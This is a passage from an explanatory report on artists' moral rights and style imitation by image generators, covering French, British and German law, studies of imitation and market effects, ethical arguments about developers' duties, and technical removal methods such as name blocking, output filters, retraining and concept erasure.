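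The politician and diarist Alan Clark won a case in 1998 under the British right against false attribution. The *Evening Standard* had published parodies of his diaries under headings that included his name, with his photograph. The columns also named the journalist who had written them, but the judge thought that a substantial number of readers would still be misled into thinking Clark was the author. Anyone was free to write in Clark's style, and the newspaper lost because of how it had presented the parodies.

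French law distinguishes a fake from an infringing copy. According to *Faux artistiques et contrefaçons* (2022), a guide for artists, a fake under an 1895 law carries an artist's signature or distinctive sign in order to deceive the buyer about who made it. Unlike copyright, this law can cover an entirely new picture, but there is no intent to deceive when a model adds a signature by accident. The law applies more readily to someone who later sells the picture knowing the signature is false. In *Les fraudes en matière artistique* (2023), a French Senate committee called the law unsuited to the variety of modern frauds. The Senate then passed a bill to reform it, which went to the National Assembly in July 2024.

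German courts deal with false attribution mainly through the general right of personality, which protects a person's identity and dignity. More than 30 years after the painter Emil Nolde's death, they applied it to forged watercolours attributed to him. GEMA relied on the same right when it complained that ChatGPT had credited altered lyrics to the original songwriters, and lost. For two of the songs, ChatGPT had credited the bands that performed them rather than the songwriters. For the others, LG München I held that the right protects people from being credited with someone else's creations, whereas the outputs were adaptations of the songwriters' own lyrics. It added that the credits affected only the songwriters' professional lives and had no consequences as serious as stigma or social exclusion.

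GEMA's alternative claim, under the attribution right in German copyright law, also failed. The court had already prohibited the outputs, so it saw no need to prohibit the use of the names separately. It did accept that an author who tolerates an altered version of her work, whether by obligation or by choice, can insist that nobody attach her name to it.

The court's reasoning may help illustrators more than it helped the songwriters. A generated picture that copies only an artist's style isn't an adaptation of her work, so if it carries a false signature, it looks much more like the Nolde forgeries. OpenAI's appeal is pending. The judgment appears to be the only published ruling from 2025 or 2026 on moral rights in a generative model's outputs, and there seems to be no official study from those years devoted to the subject.

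An output that only imitates an artist's style doesn't state who made it. A strong resemblance may lead people to guess that she did, but that doesn't make it an attribution. A signature, a caption reading "by" the artist, or a sales listing under her name would attribute the picture to her, while "in the style of" normally would not. A chatbot could also attribute it to her by telling a user that she had drawn it. In May 2026, LG München I (2026) held a search engine's operator responsible for false claims about companies in its AI-generated overviews, because it considered the overviews the operator's own content. A court could reason similarly about a false claim of authorship.

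In May 2026, the French politician Ludmann (2026) proposed, in *Amendement N°AC5*, a rule for AI outputs whose style is close enough to an identifiable author's work to create a risk of confusion. Under the rule, the author could have made a demand of the system's provider without matching the output to a specific picture. The amendment was meant for a bill that would presume, in civil disputes, that AI providers had used protected works. The committee's text of 2 June, Assemblée nationale's *Proposition de loi relative à l’instauration d’une présomption d’utilisation des contenus culturels* (2026), left the bill's only article unchanged.

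### Outputs A, B and C under French and British rules

The developer offers its model in the European Union, so French moral rights apply to what it shows the public in France. British rules matter if people in the United Kingdom can see the same outputs, for example in an online gallery.

Output A is a near copy of the illustrator's picture. If the developer displays it without her name, she could object in France to the missing credit and to any changes that spoil the picture, such as a hand with six fingers. In the United Kingdom, she would first have to assert her right to credit, and a court would consider any delay in doing so when choosing a remedy. To object to the changes, she would need evidence that they harm her reputation, which may be difficult if they are small.

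The developer should delete output A for copyright reasons anyway. Adding her name would be a poor substitute, because it would credit her with a damaged version she never approved. If she agreed to license the picture and leave it online, the developer should credit the original to her and state that a generator altered it. A British court can similarly prohibit a derogatory treatment unless it carries a disclaimer dissociating the author from it.

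Output B gives her no moral rights claim in either country if it takes only her style and doesn't carry her name, even if she hates the scene. If the gallery's caption credits the picture to her, the developer should correct the caption but can leave the picture up. Moral rights also don't support her demand that the model stop drawing in her style.

Output C is a new scene with a garbled version of her signature. British law gives her a good claim if people can still read the signature as hers. Someone who issues copies of the picture to the public or exhibits it in public can be liable even without knowing that the attribution is false. It is less clear whether an online gallery counts as a public exhibition. A user who generates the picture and keeps it private probably hasn't infringed her right.

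In France, the illustrator could argue that the signature violates the respect due to her name, but this could fail because the code ties moral rights to a work, and output C isn't hers. In a case that reached the Cour de cassation (2013), a screenwriter had objected to the use of his surname beside a soft drink's brand, and the appeal court held that he couldn't claim protection for the surname as such. The illustrator should therefore also rely on the general French protection of a person's name. The 1895 law would matter if someone knowingly sold the picture as her work.

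The developer can satisfy both countries' rules by taking output C down or publishing a version without the signature. It should also correct any caption or file data that names the artist as the author. It can tell the user who generated the picture that the signature is false, and send a copy without it.

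## Weighing whether style imitation is a harm developers ought to prevent

Output B shows a scene the Lyon illustrator never drew, and if it copies only her style, she can't use copyright or her moral rights to have it removed. The developer could still have an ethical reason to prevent pictures like it. Whether it does depends partly on how well generators imitate individual artists and how much the imitations harm those artists.

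### How closely generators imitate individual artists

In *Measuring the Success of Diffusion Models at Imitating Human Artists*, Casper, Guo and colleagues (2023) prompted Stable Diffusion 1.5 for "Artwork from" each of 70 living digital artists who published or sold work online. They then used CLIP, a model that connects words with pictures, to identify the artist named in each prompt from 73 labels. CLIP was right 81.0% of the time on average, compared with 8.6% when the researchers used random names.

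This shows that an artist's name changed the picture in a recognisable way, but not that a client would accept the result instead of the artist's work. CLIP is also a poor substitute for a human viewer. Developers train image generators with encoders like CLIP's, so CLIP and the generator may connect the same names with the same features. In a second test, Casper and colleagues compared the imitations with a real picture by each of the 70 artists and found a significant match for 63, but they used CLIP for that too.

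Moayeri, Basu and colleagues (2024) set a harder test in *Rethinking Artistic Copyright Infringements in the Era of Text-to-Image Generative Models*. They argued that a style appears across a body of work, so they compared sets of pictures rather than single ones. They trained a classifier on paintings by 372 artists, many of them famous, and it recognised 89.3% of the artists from real paintings it had not seen. They then prompted three image models with each painting's title and artist's name. They counted an artist's style as copied only if the classifier assigned at least half of the resulting pictures to that artist, which happened for 20.2% of the artists on average.

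The two results are compatible, because choosing the likeliest of 73 labels for one picture is much easier than recognising the same painter in most of a large set. Recognition rates also varied widely around the average. The classifier recognised at least three-quarters of the imitations for 16 artists, including Van Gogh and Monet, but also Cindy Sherman and Jacek Yerka, who are still alive. Both studies are now dated, since they tested early versions of Stable Diffusion and a related model.

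Dinu, Mihail and colleagues (2026), in *Back to Back with a Copy*, asked artists to judge imitations of their own work. Twelve contemporary artists each provided three works, which the researchers uploaded to Google's Gemini to be imitated. On average, the artists rated how far they recognised their own style at 4.99 out of 10, 1.41 points higher than for ChatGPT's earlier attempts. They were less impressed by the pictures as art. Ciprian Mureşan had shown communist youth as rebels and villains to mock Romanian propaganda, but both models turned them into ordinary patriotic drummers.

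These scores are rough because they cover only twelve artists, most of them from the same gallery. But the method would work on an illustrator whose name the model hasn't learned to associate with a style, because the user supplies her pictures.

### Readers' preferences for imitated prose

The best evidence that an imitation can compete with skilled human work comes from writing. For *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) recruited 28 writers from leading American creative writing programmes to write passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 acclaimed authors. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini received the same instructions, including 20 sample passages by each author. For each of 30 living authors, the researchers also trained a separate version of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on the author's complete works.

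The 28 writers and 516 college-educated general readers then compared human and AI passages without knowing which was which. In the table, an odds ratio above 1 means that readers favoured the AI passage, and one below 1 means that they favoured the human passage.

| Readers and question | AI given samples | AI trained on the author's works |
|---|---:|---:|
| Trained writers: closer to the author's style | 0.16 | 8.16 |
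| Trained writers: better written | 0.13 | 1.87 |
| General readers: closer to the author's style | 1.06 | 16.65 |
| General readers: better written | 1.82 | 5.42 |

Training on one author's books reversed the experts' verdict. Training the model and generating 100,000 words of raw text cost a median of $81 per author. The writers in the study would have charged about $25,000 for a manuscript of that length, though the $81 doesn't include the human work of turning raw text into a publishable book.

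However, the human passages were imitations too, so the experiment shows that a specially trained model can beat a talented imitator, not that readers would choose its writing over a new book by the author. The passages were also short, and nobody told the readers which ones came from a machine. Chakrabarty and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot say whether readers would still prefer the machine's passages if they knew which ones those were.

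People who care how a work was made might value an AI imitation less once they know its origin. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026), an experiment, found that many writers who discovered they had preferred AI prose began to see the value of writing in its process and intention. Art buyers may feel the same way. *But Can You Draw It Live?* (2026), a study of communities where people commission digital art, argues that customers pay for assurance of the artist's skill as well as for a picture. Such customers would not knowingly accept an AI imitation as a substitute, but a publisher who needs a cheap cover quickly might.

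### What cheap images cost artists, and what imitation adds

An illustrator can lose work because a generator imitates her style, or because it makes acceptable pictures of every kind for almost nothing. Blocking her name in prompts might reduce the losses from imitation, but it would do little about the losses from cheap pictures, which most of the economic evidence concerns.

Goldberg and Lam (2025), in *Generative AI in Equilibrium*, studied a large stock-image platform that began accepting AI images in December 2022. The platform kept them out of some markets because of legal concerns about brand names, so the researchers could compare markets with and without AI. Where the platform allowed AI images, artists who didn't use AI left at a rate of about 23%, and their sales fell substantially. But total sales rose by 39%, and buyers had more variety.

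Kim, Jin and Lee (2026), in *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?*, studied Pixiv, a Japanese site for anime and manga art, before and after the image generator NovelAI launched in October 2022. They compared illustrators with comic artists because early generators often failed to keep a character consistent between panels. A month after the launch, AI accounted for about 22% of new illustrations and 4% of new comics. Illustrators who didn't use AI cut their uploads by 10.1% relative to comic artists, and those who linked to commercial sites cut theirs by 14.3%. Their posts also attracted fewer bookmarks, which matters to artists who rely on attention to sell subscriptions.

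Books show a similar pattern. In *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran AI-detection software on the full text of 14,419 self-published novels and other genre fiction sold on Amazon. Books with more than 25% AI text made up 20% of the titles but only 12.1% of early sales. Between early 2023 and early 2026, the number of titles selling each quarter grew 19.2-fold, while revenue grew only 8.9-fold. Among titles with no detected AI text, revenue per book was lower for 2025 releases than for 2023 releases in seven of eight genres. The study is observational, so other changes in self-publishing may explain part of the fall.

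The evidence on artists' incomes is more mixed. *How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace* (Jiang, Taylor and Agnew, 2026) surveyed 378 professional artists, and 54% said AI had reduced their income. But 99% disliked generative AI, and the paper acknowledges that a survey about its effects on work may attract people with strong negative views. Christos Makridis's *The Labor Market Effect of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Artists* used American employment and census data and found little evidence of falling earnings through 2023. That study ranked occupations by exposure to language models, not image generators, so it could easily miss a loss concentrated among freelance illustrators.

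None of these studies isolates the effect of imitating a particular person, and there appears to be no published estimate of the sales a named artist has lost to imitations of her style. The closest evidence is indirect. *Generative AI and Artists* (2024) found that consumers preferred pictures made with artists' names in the prompt and were willing to pay more for artists' styles. Kim and colleagues found that illustrators reduced their uploads more when they specialised in a franchise that attracted more AI pictures, such as Pokémon. Closer substitutes seem to do more damage, but a franchise is a shared subject rather than one person's style, and the illustrators who drew Pokémon were also using characters created by someone else.

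Style imitation can harm an artist in ways that a flood of generic pictures would not. *The New Art Forgers* (Geddes, 2026) reports that in 2023 the New York artist Tomer Hanuka found 400 generated images in his style for sale under his name. But those images were also falsely attributed to him, and removing his name from the listings would have dealt with much of the harm.

### A test based on dependence

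If nobody can measure an artist's lost sales, a developer could ask whether an output depended on her work. *Creative Ownership in the Age of AI* (Liang and Lu, 2026) proposes that an output infringes on an existing work if the generator could not have produced it without that work in its training data. This rule is not current law, and Liang and Lu intend it to complement existing copyright tests.

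They represent each work as a point in a space of features and a generator as a function g that turns a collection of works C into g(C), the set of everything it can produce from them. An output infringes on a work c if it belongs to g(C) but not to g(C without c). An output is permissible if the generator could still produce it no matter which single work is removed.

Suppose a number from 0 to 10 describes how loose a picture's line is, and the training data consists of four pictures at 0, 4, 6 and 10. A generator that blends existing pictures can produce anything from 0 to 10. Without the picture at 10, it could produce nothing above 6, so everything above 6 depends on that picture. Everything below 4 depends on the picture at 0 in the same way. Only outputs between 4 and 6, a fifth of the range, depend on no single picture and are therefore permissible. If two more artists add pictures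 at 1 and 9, the permissible part grows to four-fifths, because the generator could still produce most outputs if any one picture were removed.

Liang and Lu prove that if new works rarely go far beyond existing ones (a light-tailed distribution), the permissible share approaches 100% as the collection grows. The result can differ if extreme works keep appearing (a heavy-tailed distribution). For example, if every picture so far lies between 0 and 10 and someone makes one at 50, about four-fifths of the new range depends on that one picture. Liang and Lu suggest that avant-garde art and literary fiction may be heavy-tailed and genre fiction light-tailed, but they don't estimate this from data.

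If they are right, the rule would help least in some of the markets where AI has had the clearest effect. A romance novelist may lose sales to a flood of generated romances, none of which depended on her books in particular. That loss is real, but the developer doesn't seem to have taken anything that only she could supply.

The basic model removes one work at a time, which suits a novel better than an illustrator's style. Suppose the Lyon illustrator has pictures at 9.8, 9.9 and 10, and nobody else has one above 6. An output at 8 would survive the removal of any one of her pictures, because the other two would remain, but not the removal of all three. Liang and Lu therefore extend the model to groups of works, and only this version captures her objection. They expect their main result to hold for groups of limited size, but have not proved it.

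The model also has an awkward implication for widely imitated artists. Once an imitation enters the training data as a separate work, it becomes another source of the same style, and later outputs depend less on the original artist. If users of the illustrator's adapter post thousands of pictures and the developer collects them, she could lose her claim because so many people have copied her.

Dependence also does not show that anyone acted wrongly. Liang and Lu note that their definition could apply to human creativity, and many painters could not have made their pictures without a particular teacher's work. Developers have a duty to prevent output B only if there is some further reason to treat a generator differently from a student.

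### Reasons for a duty

Many artists object first that they never consented. The illustrator put her pictures online for people to look at, and nobody asked her whether a company could train a model on them. Her objection is especially strong for the 250 pictures the developer copied in 2025, because she had already said no. But people don't normally need permission to learn from published work, so anyone making this argument has to explain why she is entitled to refuse this kind of learning. The argument also covers only her pictures. Like a legal opt-out, it would not stop the model from learning a similar style from other people's work.

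Goetze (2024) makes a related argument in *AI Art is Theft*, concluding that image generators involve an unethical kind of labour theft. The idea that people gain rights in things by working on them goes back to John Locke. The illustrator spent years developing her style, and the developer used the results in a product that competes with her for commissions. "Theft" is a strained word for this, since she still has her pictures and her skill. Unfairness is a better complaint, because the developer relied on her work, gave her nothing and reduced what she could earn from it.

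The labour argument supports payment more clearly than removal. It may also extend well beyond style imitation, as Goetze recognises, because it implies that many other AI applications rely on theft too. Someone who accepts it would have to either object to software that learned from the same pictures to describe photographs for blind people, or explain why competition with the artist makes the difference.

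A developer might have duties that an individual imitator does not, partly because of scale and speed. Malevé cites a report that users put Greg Rutkowski's name into prompts more than 400,000 times in 2022, several times the count Creative Commons mentioned. No human imitator could have met that demand. Each user made only a few pictures and could reasonably think they did no harm. Only the developer can see the total and change it, which is a good reason to place responsibility with the developer.

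Scale alone does not make an activity wrong, since cheap printing and photography also displaced skilled people and gave the public a lot in return. The argument from scale is more persuasive when many imitations copy one artist, who is harmed by a service that benefits everyone else.

Loss of control over an artistic identity seems the most distinctive harm. *Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in* (2026) points out that an artist may need years to develop a signature style, and that many artists don't want theirs in AI outputs. People can tell from a style whose work they are looking at and what that artist cares about. If strangers can produce unlimited pictures that look like an artist's work, including scenes she would refuse to draw, she may no longer be able to use her style to present herself to the public.

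An artist whose style is imitated may even have to prove that she made her own pictures. Some artists told Jiang and colleagues that they now recorded themselves at work in case someone accused them of using AI. An artist whose style has become popular with users of an image generator could be especially likely to face this suspicion.

Artists have never fully controlled how others use or perceive their styles, so the identity argument cannot support a right to stop every resemblance. It applies most strongly when people can connect the output with a particular living artist, especially if the service let users generate that output by using her name.

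### Reasons against a duty

Artists have always learned by imitation, and many would find it absurd to ask permission before copying how another painter draws trees. A developer can fairly say that its users are doing something similar. But few human imitators had the skill to reproduce a distinctive style, as Geddes observes, and this difficulty protected artists even though the law didn't. A student who spends two years copying an illustrator also usually ends up drawing differently from her. The tradition is a good reason to let human students imitate, but it doesn't settle whether a company should sell the same ability to millions of people.

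A more serious obstacle to a broad duty is that artists share styles. Moayeri and colleagues built a classifier that failed to recognise about one artist in ten, even from real paintings. One was Palma il Giovane, whose work looks much like that of other Italian Renaissance painters. Their tool for describing styles in words identified the French painter Gustave Loiseau by a combination that no other artist in their collection shared: landscape, simple colours and an impressionistic manner. A developer that blocked this combination would block much of landscape painting.

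Restrictions could also favour artists who are already famous. Detection works best with a large, well-documented body of work, and the researchers included only artists with at least 100 paintings. A studio can also hire lawyers to describe its look and demand that developers avoid it, while a young illustrator may not know whom to contact. People are less likely to type an unknown artist's name into a prompt, but cheap pictures in general may be a greater threat to that artist's income. Many of the artists whose livelihoods are most at risk would therefore benefit least from a rule against imitation.

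Users have interests of their own. A teenager who imitates a favourite illustrator may be learning what makes a picture work, and someone else may want to parody the illustrator. The philosopher Silk (2025) asks whether art would really be worse off if fewer people made a living from it but more people made it for themselves. Silk sympathises with working artists but warns against responses that expand copyright too far or suppress expression.

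These interests are a strong reason not to block a whole style, but a much weaker reason not to block a name. A user who cannot type the illustrator's name can still ask for thick outlines, muted colours and a melancholy harbour. They may have to work out what they like in her work, but that is not a serious loss of expression. Parody and criticism need more care, because they often have to identify their target.

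### If the developer licensed all its training data

If the developer had paid for every picture and had written permission to train on it, the complaint about copying without consent would disappear. Most of the labour argument would too, at least for artists who had agreed to a fair price.

The arguments from scale and identity would remain. The developer might have licensed pictures from other people who draw like the illustrator, or a user might upload a few of her works. *Opt-In Art* (2024) found that a model can learn a style from only a few examples, so artists may have little control over their styles even when developers respect their wishes about training data. Output B would look the same to her customers whether or not the developer had paid for its training data.

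In interviews with queer artists in *I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender* (2026), one participant thought that asking for consent would make generative AI much more ethical, but still worried that people would use the resulting models to make sexual images or pictures that demean others. An artist might therefore license her work for general training but refuse imitations, or allow imitations for fan art but not for advertising. *Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in* argues for this kind of case-by-case permission, which a single yes or no about training can't express.

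The licensing test suggests that developers sometimes answer the wrong complaint. A company that says it trained its model only on licensed pictures has answered an important objection to how it built the model, but an artist can still object that the model imitates their style.

### Whose style it is, and what people use it for

The case for restraint is strongest for living artists who still depend on their reputation. Van Gogh cannot lose a commission, and hardly anyone would mistake a generated picture of a petrol station in his style for a newly discovered painting. Zhang (2025), in *Preservation vs. Fabrication*, nevertheless argues that AI may help realise a dead artist's verifiable intentions but should not fabricate new works. The rule is sensible for anyone who presents a picture as something the artist made or would have made. It seems too strict for pictures openly presented as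 imitations, because it would treat a harmless exercise in an old style as a wrong against the dead. Artists who died recently are a harder case, since their families may depend on sales and the public may still associate new pictures with them.

A developer has less reason to restrict imitation of a studio's general look than to respect a request from one person. When ChatGPT's imitations of Studio Ghibli spread in 2025, Megumi Ishitani, a director of the anime series *One Piece*, complained that using AI this way "treats Ghibli so cheaply". The people who created that look could reasonably feel as insulted as an individual illustrator would. But a company would control any protection for the studio's style, and it might use that power against former animators who still draw in the style they helped to invent. Restricting imitation of a movement such as Impressionism would protect nobody's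 identity or livelihood.

Private use is usually less harmful than commercial use, because a birthday card in an illustrator's style does not compete for a publisher's money. The distinction is less clear for artists who live on small commissions, since some of them sell mostly to private customers who want a portrait of their dog or a character from a game. The developer may also earn subscription fees from private users. It can reasonably give them more freedom while still treating its own role as commercial.

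### What each position implies for output B

People who think that training requires consent would want the developer to leave the illustrator's pictures out of the next version of the model unless she agrees, and to stop profiting from outputs like B in the meantime. Under the labour argument, output B could stay if the developer paid her for her contribution. Someone worried mainly about scale would see little harm in this one picture, but would ask how many others the service had produced using her name and whether it should limit them.

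On the identity view, the developer should find out how the user obtained output B. If the user typed the artist's name, the developer should stop the name from working as a style setting and keep the picture out of its gallery and advertising. It should take her objection more seriously if the scene would embarrass her and people are likely to think she drew it.

People who emphasise artistic tradition, shared styles or users' freedom would not remove output B as long as nobody presented it as hers. Liang and Lu's test would permit it if a model trained without her pictures could produce it too. The developer could check this using models trained without her work, but that would rarely be worth the cost for one picture. Geddes would also leave the picture up, because she opposes restrictions on works that are merely similar. She suggests a law requiring an output's metadata to disclose copyrighted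 training data, so that viewers could find the original artists. This might help with an adapter made from one illustrator's pictures, but in the metadata of a general model her name would be hard to find among millions of others.

Chakrabarty and colleagues would restrict outputs further. They suggest that developers might train general models on copyrighted books if the models refused to imitate individual authors except in parody. The same condition for pictures would rule out output B if the user had asked for the illustrator's style.

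The arguments from identity and scale seem the most persuasive, since they still apply under licensing and explain why the developer has a special responsibility. They justify a limited duty. A company that sells pictures should not offer a living artist's name as a style without her permission, promote the results, or build a model specifically to imitate her. The evidence of lost income also supports some caution, but it is mostly about cheap images. Withdrawing output B would not bring back a client who would have accepted any attractive picture of a harbour.

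The developer can therefore let the user keep output B, but should refuse the next request that uses the artist's name to get another picture like it. If the user never named her and only described a quiet harbour with thick outlines and muted colours, the developer has no good ethical reason to withdraw the picture. Meeting her demand that the model stop drawing in her style would also block that request, and similar ones from people who have never heard of her.

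## Removing works, names and styles from a generator

Refusing requests that name the illustrator is one of the easiest changes a developer can make. Other changes go deeper, up to editing the model's weights or training a new model without her pictures. These usually take more work, but they don't always remove more of her style.

### Blocking a name

Name-blocking software checks each request against a list of names before the model receives it. If it deletes the illustrator's name instead of refusing the request, the user gets a picture of a harbour at dusk without her style. The list costs very little to maintain. The weights stay the same, so the block doesn't reduce picture quality or affect other artists' styles, although it may inconvenience people who share a blocked name. The list should include every form of the name that appears in captions, as the example of the painter Mossa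 suggests.

Zhang, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *From Concept Erasure to Style Purification*, tested a filter that removed artists' names from requests to Stable Diffusion. Their example pictures show that Van Gogh's style remained when a request described his brushwork and colours without naming him. Blocking names therefore satisfies an artist who objects to people using her name to request her style, but not one who objects to the imitation itself.

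### Checking outputs before users see them

An output filter examines the finished picture. A separate neural network converts it into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that similar pictures have similar lists. The developer calculates embeddings for the artist's works in advance and withholds any output whose embedding is too close to one of them. Each check needs little computing. However, the developer has to keep the artist's pictures, or at least their embeddings, which may surprise an artist who has asked it to delete everything.

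These filters suit near copies such as output A, but they miss most imitations of style. Moayeri and colleagues asked Stable Diffusion 2 for 1,500 of Van Gogh's paintings by title and compared each result with the real painting. Elements of his style appeared consistently, but the vast majority of the results were far from duplicates, so a filter set to catch copies would have let them through.

A developer could instead train a filter to recognise the style, but a single picture provides less evidence of a style than a set does. The classifier that recognised 89.3% of artists from sets of paintings named the right artist for only 72.8% of individual paintings. A stricter filter would catch more imitations, but it would also block more pictures that merely resemble the artist's work. The classifier seems more useful for checking whether a service often imitates an artist across a large sample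 of outputs. Moayeri and colleagues could train it in a few minutes, so adding another artist would take little time.

### Deleting works and training again

A developer that wants to delete an artist's works must first find them. Files from her own website are easy to identify by their addresses, but copies on other sites may have different captions or none. Searching for her name can also find the wrong pictures. Verma and colleagues found that, on average, only 60% of the pictures whose captions mentioned a person or art style showed that person or style. They searched the captions, then compared the results with up to ten reference pictures for each person or style. A developer could do the same, and could also search the whole dataset for pictures that match the artist's files, though this takes a lot of computation with billions of pictures.

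Once the developer has found the files, deleting them takes little effort. Removing 400 pictures out of billions should not noticeably affect the quality of the generator's images or its ability to produce other artists' styles.

A developer can remove the files' influence only by training a new model without them. This method is usually called the "gold standard", a term Bogen and colleagues put in quotation marks because retraining guarantees only that the deleted files did not affect the new weights.

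Retraining is also expensive. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023) reports that training Stable Diffusion 2.0 took 150,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor). At $2 an hour, this would cost $300,000, far too much to spend on each artist's request. A developer can instead collect requests and deal with them all in the next model it already plans to train.

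Stable Diffusion 2.0 also shows how much a dataset filter can miss. Its developers had removed explicit images from the training data, but when Gandikota and colleagues gave the model 4,703 test prompts, it still produced 417 pictures with exposed body parts, compared with 796 from version 1.4. An illustrator's style is probably harder to recognise automatically than nudity, so a filter for style could easily miss more.

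Retraining can be more effective against a particular output. *Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models by Unlearning Synthesized Images* (2024) reports a test in which researchers identified the training pictures that most influenced a generated picture, removed them and retrained the model. The new model could no longer produce that picture. This is encouraging for someone who wants to remove a near copy, but a style that appears in hundreds of pictures has many more sources.

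Removal may be easier in future generators. *What If This Source Had Never Been Used?* (2026) sets out conditions under which a developer can remove one source exactly by recombining a model's parts, without retraining. It also describes an earlier method in which developers train several models on different portions of the data and stop using the ones trained on an artist's work. The developer has to plan for this before training, so it won't help with most existing generators.

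### Why a style can survive without the artist's files

Deleting every image in the dataset that came from the illustrator's website may leave other copies of her pictures there under other people's captions. It also leaves work by people who imitate her. If users of the adapter have posted their results with her name in the captions, a new model could learn to connect her name with her style from those pictures alone.

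Deleting pictures from the training data could work well for a little-known artist, even though it fails for a famous one. Verma and colleagues counted about 213,000 training pictures for Van Gogh, so deleting a few hundred would achieve little. But Stable Diffusion began to imitate styles at between 112 and 241 pictures, not far below the illustrator's 400. If the developer deletes all 400 and few copies or imitations remain, the next model may not be able to imitate her by name.

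However, a user can supply the missing pictures. *Opt-In Art* trained a model on about nine million photographs after filtering out paintings, drawings and illustrations. A manual check of 10,000 of the remaining pictures found art in about 0.7% of them, mostly incidental items such as sculptures and logos. The paper then made a separate adapter for each of 17 artists, using 9 to 50 paintings per artist.

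People compared the new model's pictures with those from Stable Diffusion 1.4, which was trained on a great deal of art. When Stable Diffusion was given only the artist's name, 76.2% thought the new model matched the style better. When Stable Diffusion used a stronger method of copying style from an example, only 31.5% preferred the new model. Training on art still helped, but the new model could imitate a style reasonably well without it.

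Deleting an artist's works can still stop the developer from supplying her style. In the experiment, the photograph model learned each style only after someone gave it that artist's paintings. Without an adapter or an uploaded picture, it would have had little information about how the artist painted. But deletion can't prevent a user who has 20 of her pictures from supplying the style instead.

### Erasing a style from a trained model

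Concept erasure changes the weights of an existing model. Gandikota and colleagues developed one of the best-known methods, Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), which needs only the name of the style and no pictures. It starts with two identical copies of a model, keeps one unchanged and trains the other to predict noise differently when a request mentions the artist. In the form that *FlowErase-RL* (2026) describes, the training minimises a squared difference:

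L = ‖ε(xₜ, c, t) − [ε₀(xₜ, t) − η(ε₀(xₜ, c, t) − ε₀(xₜ, t))]‖²

- L is the error that training tries to reduce, averaged over many examples.
- xₜ is a partly noisy picture, and t is the step in the denoising process, which determines how much noise remains.
- c is the text to erase, such as an artist's name.
- ε(xₜ, c, t) is the edited model's prediction of the noise when it receives that text.
- ε₀(xₜ, c, t) is the original model's prediction with the same text, and ε₀(xₜ, t) is its prediction without any text.
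- η, the Greek letter eta, sets the strength of the erasure.
- ‖ ‖² means the sum of the squared differences between two predictions.

The part in round brackets after η is how much the artist's name changes the original model's prediction. ESD trains the edited model to shift its prediction in the opposite direction. Suppose the original model predicts 0.5 at one point in a picture without any text and 0.7 with the artist's name, so the name adds 0.2. If η is 1, the edited model learns to predict 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 when given the name, which now steers the picture away from the artist's style.

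Gandikota and colleagues tested erasing five styles from Stable Diffusion, including Kelly McKernan's. In their small study, thirteen people looked at five real works in each style and rated from 1 to 5 how likely another picture was to be by the same artist. Real works by that artist averaged 3.85 and Stable Diffusion's imitations averaged 3.21. After erasure, the imitations' average fell sharply to 1.12.

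The developer can also choose which weights to edit. One version of ESD changes only the layers that connect the words of a request to the picture. It removes the style mainly when the request names the artist, so it serves much the same purpose as a name block, but inside the model. Another version edits the other layers and removes more of the style itself, but when the researchers used it to erase Van Gogh's style, it also removed features from other artists' styles.

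Both versions depend on what the model has learned to associate with the name. If the captions on the illustrator's pictures didn't include her name, erasing it might change very little, even if the model had learned to draw like her.

### What recent tests of erasure found

*Erasing More Than Intended?* (Amara, Humayun and colleagues, 2025) erased 15 artists from Stable Diffusion, one at a time, and checked how well each edited model could still imitate similar artists. *Holistic Unlearning Benchmark* (Moon, Lee and colleagues, 2024) tested ten artists' styles with about 10,000 varied requests for each. The table's two recognition rates come from the first paper, and its figures for remaining style and time needed come from the second.

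| Method | Erased artist still recognised | Similar artists still recognised | Pictures still showing the erased style | Minutes on one GPU |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No erasure | 72.3% | 69.0% | 63.8% | 0 |
| UCE | 21.1% | 61.0% | 36.3% | 0.1 |
| MACE | 20.2% | 49.2% | 19.6% | 136 |
| ESD | 15.1% | 40.3% | 9.8% | 106 |
| Receler | 8.7% | 22.8% | 3.8% | 100 |

The methods that removed more of the target style also did more damage to similar artists' styles. Receler, the most thorough of the four, cut recognition of similar artists by about two-thirds. A developer that used it for the illustrator could make the model worse at imitating artists who had never complained, some of whom might have licensed their styles. UCE did much less damage and took only seconds, but it left the target style in more than a third of the pictures.

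More computation doesn't guarantee a better result. Another method in Moon and colleagues' comparison, SA, took almost 20 days on one GPU and left the style in 19.9% of pictures, about the same as MACE. SA also roughly doubled the standard measure of how far the model's pictures differ from real photographs, while the other methods changed it much less.

These percentages depend on automatic systems that make mistakes. The one that Moon and colleagues used to detect styles was right 82.5% of the time on a separate set of art. The large differences between methods are probably real, but a gap of one or two percentage points is weak evidence that one method is better.

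Newer methods have reduced the trade-off in some tests. *Semantic Surgery* (2025) erased 100 artists' styles while trying to keep 100 others, and general picture quality matched the original model's. *FlowErase-OPD* (2026) reports that the newer model FLUX.1 no longer produced a recognisable Van Gogh style for any of 50 prompts. *Weeding Out Bad Seeds* (2026) tested ten styles with 5,000 pictures each and found that an adaptive version of its method preserved other styles and subjects better while removing at least as much of the target style.

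In 2026, three papers by other researchers still reported side effects. In *ForceForget*, four existing methods, including ESD, also damaged Picasso's style when they erased Van Gogh's. *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models* found that ESD removed styles well but significantly reduced picture quality. *Obliviate* reports a similar trade-off in autoregressive generators, which build a picture piece by piece instead of removing noise. Stronger erasure generally removed more but could noticeably reduce quality.

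Most of these tests use famous dead artists or broad categories such as Cubism and cartoons. *Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) is more relevant because it includes McKernan and checks whether other artists' styles remain. A working illustrator's style may be easier to erase than Van Gogh's if the model has learned less of it, but results for Van Gogh can't establish that.

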